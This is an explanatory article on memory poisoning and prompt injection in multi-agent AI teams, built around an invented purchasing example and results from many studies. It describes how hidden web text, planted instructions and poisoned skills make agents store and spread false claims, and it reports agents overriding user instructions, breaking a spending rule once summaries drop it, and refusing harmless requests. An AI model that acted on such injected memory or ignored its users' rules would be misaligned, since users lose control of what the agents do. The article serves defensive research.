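# Limiting, auditing and resetting conversational memory in multi-agent AI systems

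## Conversational memory in a team of agents, and how it fails

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, to pursue a goal. A multi-agent system joins two or more of them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system as a network of agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact by sending messages or changing a shared environment. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task and assigns the parts to the others.

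A language model on its own retains nothing between calls. It can only use what fits in its context window, the text it can read at one time, so the software around the model keeps adding earlier messages, summaries and records to that window. This material is the agent's conversational memory. A team of agents could hardly finish a job longer than a single exchange without it, but it can also carry false or hostile statements from one agent to another. A statement that one agent reads on a web page on Monday can reach a different agent on Friday, long after the page itself has left the context window.

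### What an agent remembers, and who can read it

An agent's most immediate memory is its message history, which contains the user's requests, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results, and messages from other agents. A history belongs to one session, a continuous run of a conversation or task. When a long task produces more history than the context window holds, many systems run compaction, in which a model replaces the older history with a shorter summary so that work can continue.

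Persistent memory is stored outside the context window and remains after the session ends. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides it into factual memory (preferences, policies and facts about the user's world), experience memory (the agent's past actions and their results) and procedural memory (step-by-step instructions that the agent loads for similar tasks). The paper rates procedural memory as the higher-impact target because an agent follows a procedure directly, whereas a fact only informs its reasoning.

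Storage formats vary. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares five memory systems, including one that keeps linked notes, one that builds a graph of entities and relations, and one that extracts separate facts. People can read entries in these formats alongside their sources. Some newer designs instead store memory as a matrix of numbers. Correcting a fact in such a matrix requires evidence that links particular updates to the fact's later recall (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*).

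An agent's message history is normally private. When a worker agent sends a report to the orchestrator, the orchestrator may never see the tool calls behind it. Shared memory is conversational memory that several agents can read, such as a common notes file or database. Permission to read it is separate from permission to write to it, so an agent that can only read the file may pick up a false entry but cannot add one. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, describes the risk as a transfer of trust. An agent that reads another agent's memory takes on the hidden errors in it along with the useful content.

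### How a message travels through the team

In a star topology, worker agents exchange messages only with a central orchestrator. A team of n agents therefore has n − 1 links, and a statement from one worker reaches another in two steps. Because all messages pass through the orchestrator, it is a convenient place to check them. But if the orchestrator accepts a false statement, it can spread the error to every worker by including it in their assignments.

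In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. A chain of n agents has n − 1 links, as a star does, but a statement may need n − 1 steps to get from one end to the other, and every agent on the way may shorten or reword it. The last agent sees only its neighbour's version. In a mesh, every agent can write directly to every other, so a statement can reach any agent in one step. This takes n(n − 1)/2 links, or 45 in a team of ten, compared with nine for a star or a chain. An agent in a mesh can ask several others to confirm a claim, but a false claim can also spread by more routes, and no single agent sees all the messages.

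Real teams mix these arrangements, and shared memory can bypass them. If ten agents send messages in a star but all read one notes file, a false line in that file reaches each of them in one step. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that the choice of communication topology, division of roles and memory sharing affects which threats a team faces. They also argue that analysing agents one at a time cannot predict how a team will behave, which is a reason for caution in applying the many single-agent memory experiments to teams.

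Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security specialist, demonstrated the weakness of chains of agents on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase and several other organisations. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), an agent that received a hostile instruction could pass it on as an ordinary task. The next agent carried it out because it came from inside the system, which might have rejected the same request from an outsider. These attacks relied on live messages and did not need stored memory. Another researcher, Markus Vervier, considers them a form of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction.

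Unintentional errors can spread the same way. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a case in which one agent extracts the wrong user number from a conversation, and a second agent treats the number as valid and fetches the wrong person's account. A generative model produced the paper's initial list of threats and an expert then reviewed it, so the case shows how such an error can spread but not how often this happens.

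The idea that attacks can spread between agents goes back to two 2024 papers. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues simulated up to one million agents chatting in random pairs, and showed that a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training) could pass between them like an infection. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari showed a similar spread using text that gets each agent to copy it into its own output, and proposed message tags as part of the defense.

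### An equipment purchase

The examples from here on use an invented team. An orchestrator takes instructions from a user who needs equipment, a researcher reads web pages to find products and suppliers, and a buyer places the orders. At the start, the user tells the orchestrator to "ask before spending over $500". This rule must be kept through every summary, hand-over and reset until the buyer pays.

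While comparing prices, the researcher opens a web page that falsely says a certain supplier is already approved. The researcher may note this as a claim from a web page, but the claim must not become a trusted fact that the buyer acts on.

### The life of one entry

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false or hostile entry stored so that it misleads agents later. The entry goes through several steps before it does harm, and a different defence can act at each step.

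Dash and colleagues identify four ways that text can be written into persistent memory. External text can contain an explicit instruction to remember something. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, can include one to save whatever seems relevant. Compaction can carry text over from the history, and some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Text from the supplier page can enter memory without an explicit command, since an agent instructed to keep relevant purchasing information has good reason to save the name of an approved supplier.

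Dash and colleagues tested six classes of attack on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES. On average, 50.46% of the attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful if the memory store ended up containing the attacker's text or a paraphrase of it, so the figure does not measure any resulting damage. The tests involved single agents, and the threat model excludes memory shared by several users. Before the software saves a candidate entry, a defence can check it and attach provenance, a record of who or what the statement came from and how it has changed since.

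Summarising can alter the claim itself. "A web page lists this supplier as approved" is longer than "supplier approved", and a model that has to save space may well write the shorter version. Dash and colleagues observe that compaction prompts typically do not require the model to distinguish trusted from untrusted sources, and that a claim can look important just because several inputs repeat it. In PASB, an experiment described by Lin and colleagues, a user supplied a claim in one session and the experimenters tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes were sometimes worded more confidently than the user's claim. Editing the notes reduced the agents' later reliance on the claim, so the wording evidently mattered. Limits on how much old history enters a summary apply at this step, as do instructions to keep sources and user rules intact.

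During storage, the memory system indexes the entry, may merge it with related ones, and may eventually drop it. Lin and colleagues warn that keeping the entries agents used most often or most recently can preserve a hostile entry and discard a legitimate one. Separate stores for different agents or sessions confine a bad entry to the store it entered. Saved versions allow memory to be returned to an earlier state later, which is called a rollback.

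Retrieval brings the entry back. Yang and colleagues write the cycle down formally. Let M_t be the state of memory after session t, let τ_t be the full record of that session, and let x_t be the user's request at its start. Then

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t) and c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t),

where U stands for everything the memory system does when it writes, ρ for its search, and c_t for the text that the search places in front of the agent. A false approval that enters during session 3 can therefore act through memory from session 4 onwards, and only when the search returns it. A defence can check what comes back from the search, or restrict which agent may receive it.

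The benchmark runs a single agent through 155 sequences of tasks and plants one hostile text in one tool result. It distinguishes persistence, where a memory search returns the original entry, from propagation, where the search returns a newer entry created in a later session. Propagation can happen when an agent acts on the false text and then records what it did. Deleting the original entry does not remove the newer ones. All five memory systems were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Attack success rose by roughly 2% to 31% when an optimiser tailored the text to the memory system.

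Then one agent passes the claim to another. The orchestrator tells the buyer that the supplier is approved, and the buyer sees only a message from another agent on its team, not the web page behind it. The claim can seem even more credible once the team has stored it as its own experience. An auditor, meaning a model or program that reads messages or records and flags suspicious ones, can check the message when it is handed over. Separation can also keep the message from agents that don't need it.

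The last chance to stop a false claim in memory is when the agent acts on it. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which a sufficiently prominent retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called, and in what order. The payment tool can block any order over $500 until the user confirms it, without having to judge whether the memory is true. If the order goes through anyway, the buyer's record ("ordered from approved supplier") enters memory as more support for the false claim. After that, the memory can only be repaired, either by rollback or by a reset, which discards an agent's memory and restarts it from a known state.

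### Contamination and loss

The supplier claim is an example of contamination, in which something false or hostile gets into memory and spreads. The spending rule is vulnerable to loss, in which something true and necessary disappears. Loss can happen without an attacker. For example, a summary of a long price comparison may keep forty product names but omit the rule the user typed at the beginning, and the buyer then spends $2,000 without asking anyone.

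Defences against contamination can cause loss, since most work by removing or withholding text. Deleting the oldest messages removes an old injected instruction, but in the purchasing team it would also remove the user's rule, which is the oldest message. Withholding everything the researcher found on the web would block the false approval, but also the prices the buyer needs. Lin and colleagues describe the same trade-off in work by Karunanidhi (2026) on false assertions in retrieved memory. Stronger penalties on entries from untrusted sources could recover accuracy in the cases studied, but could also exclude legitimate evidence.

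How much a clean-up destroys depends partly on how the system wrote its memories. LinEra, a system that Lin and colleagues discuss, deletes a source together with every stored memory whose writer could see that source. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the system had summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it had worked through four turns at a time. The F1 score for answers to later questions, which measures overlap with the correct answers, fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn windows, before the system had rebuilt any memories from what was left. The test involved no team of agents, but a team that condenses an entire purchase into one summary would have the same problem when it tried to remove the supplier claim.

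The two failures can also make each other worse. As long as the $500 rule stays in memory, the buyer has to ask the user before placing a large order with the supposedly approved supplier, which gives the user a chance to notice that nobody approved the supplier. If a defence discards the rule but misses the false approval, the user loses that chance and the team is worse off than with no defence.

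### Memory poisoning outside research

The clearest evidence of real attempts to manipulate an assistant's memory comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make an AI assistant remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. Many sat behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on ordinary business websites. Microsoft attributed every case to a real company, not to hackers or scammers. It counted attempts, whose effect varied with the assistant and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

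Researchers have also attacked the memory of commercial products. In the tests in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini stored invented memories about a user from material the user had not written. Cisco's researchers found a way, since fixed, to compromise the memory of the coding agent Claude Code. Habler says that one poisoned entry could spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). *Trust your AI agents?*, from IT Pro, describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint that is close to the purchasing example. Hidden text on a web page led a travel assistant to store a fake provider as a trusted fact and recommend it later.

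Criminal use of memory poisoning looks rare so far. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) that attackers are not yet using the technique broadly and that most demonstrations come from security researchers. A roundup of AI security incidents from the third quarter of 2026, summarised in SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, fits his account. Its three main cases were a break-in by agents under evaluation, malware that spread through software packages, and a malicious package that an agent published. None depended on poisoned conversational memory, although some of the malware exploited the configuration files of coding assistants and could persist that way.

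Some of the components that people install for their agents contain hostile instructions. The security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 26% of the agent skills that Ox flagged as suspicious. A skill is a ready-made procedure, so loading a malicious one exposes an agent in much the same way as retrieving a bad procedure from its own memory. With a skill, however, the attacker publishes the procedure openly and does not have to get the agent to write it.

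None of these reports documents a criminal attack on the shared memory of a working team of agents. Microsoft's cases concerned individual assistants, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that the structure of multi-agent systems permits the threats they study, but that few people have yet observed them in practice. Kasabji, however, expects poisoned context to start spreading between systems as agents do more of their work together.

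## Measuring what a defence costs the team

When a defence deletes or withholds memory, the team loses whatever that memory would have contributed. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues include the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination in their definition of multi-agent security. However, most security benchmarks test single agents, as Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues point out in *TAMAS*, a dataset of attacks on teams. Much of the evidence on how useful memory is to a team therefore comes from performance research, which compares teams with memory switched on and off.

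### What a team gains from memory

Without shared memory, two agents may each look up the same price or work out the same intermediate result. In *Learning to Share* (2026), teams of agents working in parallel with a common memory completed more tasks than parallel teams without one, and their mean completion time was an average of 8.4 minutes shorter. A language model chose which intermediate steps to admit to the memory, which gave better accuracy than admitting every step but needed extra computation.

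Memory also keeps decisions consistent. If the user changes the delivery address halfway through a purchase, the orchestrator and the buyer both need the new one. *Token Coherence* (2026) reports that in every framework it examined, when an agent changes a document, the orchestrator puts the complete new version into the next prompt of every agent that might need it. Tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads and writes text, and providers usually charge by the token. Twenty edits to a 5,000-token document in a team of ten would use a million tokens. A defence that restricts sharing may therefore save money even if it makes the team worse at its job.

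A team cannot finish some tasks without shared memory. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two of four agents half of a calculation each, with a store for notes as the only possible route between them. Both agents submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs when the store was shared (47 of 50 in a second, independent implementation) and in none when the stores were private. By design, neither agent could solve the task alone, so this is a worst case for separating agents. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reports a less extreme test, in which benign performance in a mesh rose from 81.0% to 97.6% with shared memory.

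Abrahamsson's group also found that coordination could depend on a single sentence in the prompt. When they removed the instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, agents using GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in only 1 of 50 runs, down from all 50. A defence that rewrites prompts could harm coordination in a similar way without deleting any memory.

The most detailed comparison of teams with and without memory is in *G-Memory* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which concerns the reuse of earlier solutions. Its memory stores three kinds of record after each task: the messages the agents exchanged, the task and whether it succeeded, and general lessons that a model draws from it. For a new task, the system finds similar earlier ones and follows links from them to related tasks. It then gives each agent the lessons and shortened message excerpts that suit its role. In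 one example, a team had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, and the search returned an earlier task, putting a clean egg in a microwave, in which one agent had stopped another from skipping the washing.

Zhang and colleagues tested this memory in three existing team frameworks, on five benchmarks that cover simulated household tasks, science experiments, planning games, question answering and fact checking. With GPT-4o-mini, the average score rose from 48.27 to 57.18 in AutoGen, from 43.12 to 50.88 in DyLAN and from 42.01 to 51.95 in MacNet. The largest gain, with a different model, was from 58.21% to 79.10% on household tasks. The teams without memory could still exchange messages during a task, so these gains measure only the value of experience from earlier tasks. A defence that wiped memory after every task would lose roughly 8 to 10 points here. The experiment does not measure how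 shortening the conversation within a task would affect scores.

Other memory designs did worse than no memory. ChatDev's memory, which stores only the results of past tasks, lowered the average score in all three frameworks, by 2.04, 4.89 and 0.51 points. G-Memory's score on household tasks in AutoGen dropped by 7.71% when it retrieved five earlier tasks instead of one or two. On the planning games in AutoGen, Zhang and colleagues report that G-Memory gained 10.32% using 1.4 million additional tokens, while MetaGPT's memory gained 4.07% using 2.2 million.

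A defence's effect on performance also depends on which part of the memory it removes. With the model Qwen-2.5-14b in AutoGen, dropping the message excerpts and keeping the lessons lowered scores by 5.24 points on the planning games and 2.66 on fact checking. Dropping the lessons and keeping the excerpts lowered them by 0.78 points on the planning games and 8.16 on fact checking. A defence that discards old conversations but keeps short conclusions would therefore have reduced performance fairly little on fact checking but substantially on the planning games.

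Later results are mixed. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), memory usually raised teams' task scores but improved coordination less reliably. On research tasks, one model's task score rose by 10.67, but its coordination score fell enough to leave the combined score slightly below that of the team without memory. *DPBench* (2026) reports no detectable effect. Five agents competing for the same resources reached deadlock, where none can proceed, in 90.0% of runs without memory, 85.0% when they remembered the last three steps, and 90.0% when they remembered the last five. Each memory condition had only 20 runs, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

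Single-agent results show a similar spread. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which tasks in later sessions depend on earlier ones. Task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when a long context window alone replaced an active memory system. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) compared memory designs with agent baselines such as Reflexion. Memories that kept guidance inferred from past runs did worse than plain records of those runs in seven of nine settings, so deleting the inferred guidance might not have hurt those agents' performance.

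### Lost history without an attack

Teams also lose memory by accident, and a defence adds to these losses. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 traces (records of complete runs) from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. Human experts helped develop the categories, and a language model then assigned most of the labels. Loss of conversation history made up 2.80% of the failures and conversation resets another 2.20%.

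*EDGE* (2026), a later work on tracing errors in teams, restates the two definitions. In a loss of history, an agent fails to retain or use earlier context. In a conversation reset, the conversation starts over and the team loses context or progress. This accidental reset can destroy the same finished work as a deliberate one.

Step repetition is a much larger category in the catalogue, at 15.7%. Some of it may also be a memory problem, since an agent with no record of a finished step has good reason to repeat it. But an agent can also repeat a step that is still in its context window, so adding the whole 15.7% to the memory failures would be wrong.

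The low figures for lost history come from systems that were designed to keep it and mostly did, so they don't show that a team can safely do without it. They also don't show how often a lost message would have made a task fail. *Token Coherence* notes that the systems in the catalogue had failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. Anyone testing a defence therefore needs to know the same team's success rate without the defence, or they will attribute failures to it that would have happened anyway.

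*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a newer catalogue that puts more weight on how agents respond to one another. It covers 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. Problems with correcting errors and reaching a decision were the most common, and many appeared only after the agents had seen each other's responses. Sometimes the group suppressed a correct minority answer. A defence that treats disagreement as a sign of attack could make this worse, because it may remove the only correct answer.

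### Benefit, cost and false alarms

Let A₀ be the attack success rate without a defence and A_D the rate with it. Let S₀ and S_D be benign task success without and with the defence, in both cases with no attack present. Then

benefit = A₀ − A_D and cost = S₀ − S_D.

The benefit and the cost are both differences in percentage points. If the false supplier approval leads the purchasing team to place a bad order in 40 of 100 attempts without the defence and 10 of 100 with it, the benefit is 30 points. If the team completes 80 of 100 ordinary purchases without the defence and 72 with it, the cost is 8 points. The cost can be negative, since some memories make a team worse.

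How much a defence obstructs the team's work has to be measured in tests without an attack. During an attack, the defence can also raise task success by stopping the attacker, and a single figure shows only the combined effect. Task success under attack is still worth reporting separately. It is the share of the user's tasks that the team completes correctly while someone is trying to mislead it. For example, a buying agent that rejects a false supplier and then orders nothing has stopped the attack but failed to get the user's equipment.

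A defence's false alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags or blocks, out of all the harmless items it checks. A low rate per message can still disrupt a team that sends many messages. If an auditor flags 2% of harmless messages and a purchase takes 40 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, assuming the errors are independent. If each alarm halts the work until the user responds, more than half of these purchases would stop at least once.

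Tokens and delay are easier to measure. Tokens per completed task are more informative than tokens per run, because a team that gives up early uses few tokens per run. Delay depends on the topology. A two-second check at each hand-over adds 18 seconds to a chain of ten agents, which has nine hand-overs. In a star, some checks can run at the same time, unless they all wait for the orchestrator.

Combining security and usefulness into one score can make a useless system look good. If a test consists of 90 attacks and 10 ordinary tasks, and the score is the share of correct responses, an agent that refuses every request scores 90%. Averaging the success rates on attacks and ordinary tasks would make the problem clearer, but the average depends on how much weight each rate gets, and a security team and a purchasing department would probably choose different weights.

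### Instructions and vaccines in a simulated laboratory

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of the trade-off in a team. They simulated a chemical laboratory run by seven agents with different roles, including a project manager and an engineer who controlled a robot. The team's task was to find better conditions for making porous crystalline materials. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one of the other five a malicious instruction designed to make the robot cause an explosion. The instruction usually had to pass through several agents to reach the engineer. The agents rarely passed it on word for word, so a filter looking for the original text would probably miss the new versions.

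The researchers compared four defences with no defence. Two were safety instructions in each agent's system prompt. The passive version told the agent to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told it to try to stop them from spreading. The other two were "vaccines", invented memories of having received a malicious request and handled it safely. In the passive vaccine the agent refused the request, and in the active one it also warned its colleagues. The vaccines used unrelated scenarios, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to an address, so the agents did not learn from them which attack to expect.

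The researchers ran 36 simulations for each combination of five OpenAI models and the five conditions, using each of 12 malicious prompts three times. They measured robustness as the share of simulations that ended without the explosion.

A second experiment measured cooperation. The researchers took 30 agents from earlier simulations, each with a history of seven messages, added a defence, and gave each agent harmless but unusual instructions. GPT-4o judged whether the agents followed them. The method section reports six models and 5,400 trials, which matches 30 agents × six models × five conditions × six instructions. The results cover only five models, which would make 4,500 trials.

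These are the averages over the five models:

| Condition | Simulations without the explosion | Harmless unusual requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Active vaccines reduced attack success by 13.3 points, from 23.3% to 10.0%, with no loss of acceptance on average. Active instructions reduced it by 11.1 points, but acceptance fell by 26.4 points. Each average has a standard error of about two points, so the two defences are too close in robustness to rank with confidence, but the difference in acceptance is far larger than the error.

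The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-4o-mini avoided the explosion in 50.0% of simulations with or without passive vaccines, but in 86.1% with active ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo avoided it in 86.1% of simulations with no defence, but in 72.2% with passive vaccines and 66.7% with active ones. With 36 simulations per condition, one simulation changes the result by 2.8 percentage points, so the smaller differences between individual models mean little. Even if none of the 36 simulations ends in an explosion, a true failure rate of up to about 8% is still plausible.

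With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is the clearest case of a safe system that is hardly usable. It had no explosions, but it accepted only 16.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 91.7% when undefended. A score that gave robustness 80% of the weight would still put it slightly ahead of the undefended system, by 83.3 to 82.8. With passive vaccines, the same model also had no explosions and still accepted 91.7% of the harmless requests.

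### Why accounts of the study disagree

The paper gives some basis for two different readings: some accounts credit it with a defence that does not reduce collaboration, while others cite it as evidence that defences damage collaboration. Its abstract says that the four defences as a group tend to reduce collaboration, and their average acceptance is 72.0%, about 15 points below that of the undefended agents. But the instructions account for the whole drop, and according to the paper's discussion, the vaccines did not reduce cooperation for most models.

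The experiments did not measure task performance, although *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the security tax as a loss of both collaboration efficiency and task performance. Peigné and colleagues do not report whether the laboratory found better conditions for its materials, and they say that acceptance is only a proxy for collaboration. In the terms used above, a refused harmless request is closer to a false alarm than to a failed task, because a team might refuse several odd requests and still complete its work, or accept all of them and fail to complete it.

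The test requests probably exaggerate how much the instructions hinder the agents. In the appendix to Peigné-Lefebvre's preprint of *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), all six harmless requests concern toxic or radiation hazards. An agent told to beware of suspicious messages has some reason to hesitate over these, but might not hesitate over an ordinary request for a price list. The results are therefore a poor guide to how the same instructions would affect the purchasing team.

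The robustness measure also has a weakness, because it gives a team that stalled the same credit as one that recognised the attack and went back to work. A simulation ended when the explosion happened, when the agents stopped sending messages, or when they reached a message limit, and only the explosion counted against the defence. The study covered only one laboratory and one type of attack, with models from 2023 and 2024. Current models may respond differently to both the attacks and the vaccines.

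Even so, the vaccine result is good evidence that a defence can make a team safer without making its agents more suspicious of everything. This may be because the invented memory gives an agent an example of a malicious request, while a general warning leaves it to guess what one looks like. The experiments did not test this explanation.

Vaccines also depend on the kind of memory that other defences remove. Each vaccine was inserted as the agent's first memory, so a system that drops the oldest messages would delete it, just as it would delete the $500 rule, and the agent would continue unprotected.

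## Limiting history by truncation and summary

Most agent programs already shorten their history to keep long tasks within the context window. They usually drop the oldest messages, blank out old tool results, or replace older history with a summary. Shortening is also a crude defence, since text that has left the window can no longer mislead the agent directly. Researchers have measured the effects mostly on single agents with long histories.

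### Sliding windows

A sliding window of size k keeps the k most recent messages. When message t arrives, the model sees only messages t − k + 1 to t. The method needs no extra model call, and its effect is easy to predict. If the researcher in the purchasing team has a window of 20 messages and opens the false supplier page at message 30, the page drops out of the window when message 50 arrives. But if the researcher repeats the claim in message 45, that copy stays until message 65 arrives, and each later repetition keeps the claim in the window longer.

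The user's spending rule was message 1, so it disappears at message 21, well before the false claim does. Some programs therefore keep the oldest message as well as the latest ones. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) compared the two variants in sessions where an early message set a rule and a later request invited the agent to break it. Agents broke the rule in 38% of episodes with a plain window, and in none when the window also kept the oldest message. The team framework AutoGen includes a plain message buffer, and a single DeepSeek-V4 agent using that buffer broke the rule in all 20 runs. Keeping the first message is an easy improvement, but it doesn't preserve a rule that the user adds halfway through the job.

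### Removing old tool outputs

Tool results take up most of a typical history. In preliminary tests with a coding agent, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, found that they made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. Observation masking removes only this material. At turn t, the program replaces the tool result o_i from each earlier turn i as follows:

o′_i = p_i if i < t − M, and o′_i = o_i otherwise,

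where p_i is a short placeholder saying that the program has omitted some text, and M is the number of recent turns it leaves intact. The agent's own reasoning and its tool calls stay, and so do the system prompt and the user's request.

Lindenbauer and colleagues tested masking with M = 10 on 500 software problems, with a limit of 250 turns for each. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, masking cut the average cost per problem from $1.29 to $0.61, and the solve rate stayed about the same (53.4% without masking, 54.8% with it). Masking also made Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode cheaper, but its solve rate fell from 40.4% to 36.4%. Using model-written summaries instead saved a similar amount but did not consistently raise the solve rate, which was only 31.4% for Gemini in thinking mode.

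Anthropic sells a version of this method in its programming interface. By default, once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, the interface removes the oldest tool results first and keeps the three most recent tool uses. In tests of its own product, the company reports a 29% improvement on an internal set of search tasks, or 39% in combination with a tool for storing notes, and 84% fewer tokens in a search test of 100 turns. Token counts can overstate the financial savings, because providers store the opening part of a prompt and charge less for it if it has not changed since the last call. Anthropic's documentation warns that clearing old results invalidates this stored part. A program that clears a little at every turn may therefore save less money than one that waits and clears a lot.

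As a defence, masking has an advantage over a sliding window, because the $500 rule is not a tool result and so stays in the history. Masking removes the false supplier page but keeps anything the researcher wrote about it. If the researcher wrote "supplier approved", the agent still has that claim but not the page that would show where it came from. Masking also only slows the growth of the history, so a job that runs long enough still needs compaction.

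### Compaction

*RECAP* (2026) describes a typical compaction step. The program prompts the agent to write a hand-over summary of its progress, main observations and possible next steps. It then builds a new context from the original task instruction, the summary and the last k steps, and the agent continues from there. At the next compaction, the agent summarises its current context, including the previous summary. Lindenbauer and colleagues tested a system in which the model summarised 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten unchanged.

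*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) writes the process as a recursion. Let z̄ be the agent's context after its latest action and the result of that action, B the largest context the program allows, and C the summariser. Then the next context z is

z = z̄ if |z̄| ≤ B, and z = C(z̄; B) if |z̄| > B.

After a compaction, the summary z is the only history available to the agent and to later compactions. If z omits a detail, the agent can recover it only from another source, such as a file.

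Programs differ in what they keep unchanged when they summarise the history. The set-up in *RECAP* always keeps the task instruction word for word. By default, OpenCode, a widely used open-source coding agent, starts the new context with only the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue, so a rule in the user's first message carries over only if the summary repeats it.

### Effects on long tasks

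In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran OpenCode on three sets of long tasks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small language models. They triggered compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the two GPT models for which they report most results averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

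The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the research papers with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. None of the alternatives Salle and colleagues tried, including saving the full history to a file the agent could consult, beat an ordinary summary by the agent itself, and some did worse. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, while Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. The study used only three papers and two runs per setting, so small differences mean little.

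Training can improve the summaries. *CompactionRL* (2026) used the same reward to train models to write summaries and perform tasks, and improved results on two coding benchmarks without enlarging the context. But a reward for finishing the task does not specifically train a model to preserve a rule if the task can succeed without it.

Salle and colleagues argue that benchmarks like theirs make compaction look safer than it is, because the goal never changes and the agent's work sits in files it can reread. They cite earlier research in which a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on a web search benchmark but 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the input. The purchasing team probably falls between these two cases, because the buyer can look up a price again but the user's instructions may exist only in the conversation.

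### Why a summary is not a reliable filter

Summaries discard some hostile text. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) planted attacks in material that a single agent read while doing banking, office and travel tasks. Across several summarisers and prompts, 918 of 1,472 summaries (62%) no longer contained the attacker's account number, email address or link.

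What the summaries kept depended largely on the task and the prompt. Under a prompt that asked for exact recipients and amounts, they kept the attacker's identifier in 80% of banking episodes and 65% of office episodes. Such a prompt is sensible because an agent needs account numbers to pay bills, but it preserves false numbers along with true ones. With the default prompt of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the identifier survived about as often, or more often, when the researchers added up to 64 blocks of harmless tool calls to the history.

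Newer models are good at recognising hostile instructions. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 marked the attacker's identifier as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. When the same kind of identifier appeared as ordinary data, such as the account number in a landlord's notice, both models kept it and mostly left it unmarked.

Fei and colleagues prove that better prompts or models cannot fully solve this. Consider any system that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts a value from a legitimate document, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged document. Then

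p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where P_L and P_A are the distributions of the text that the system reads in the two cases. TV is their total variation distance, which is 0 if the two kinds of text look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. With a distance of 0.2, a system that accepts 95% of genuine supplier approvals must accept at least 75% of forged ones. If the forgery is perfect, it must accept both equally often. The false approval in the purchasing example is a plain statement of fact on a web page, so a summariser has little to go on.

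### Rules that disappear

Summaries omit rules more often than facts about the task. Salle and colleagues gave models program-rebuilding tasks in which the first message set three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. The average number of rules missing per summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

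The same study examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. Summaries dropped 6.2% of users' feature requests, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the task, and that the rules are needed only to continue it correctly. They could not show that lost rules caused violations, because in their runs the cheating began before the first compaction.

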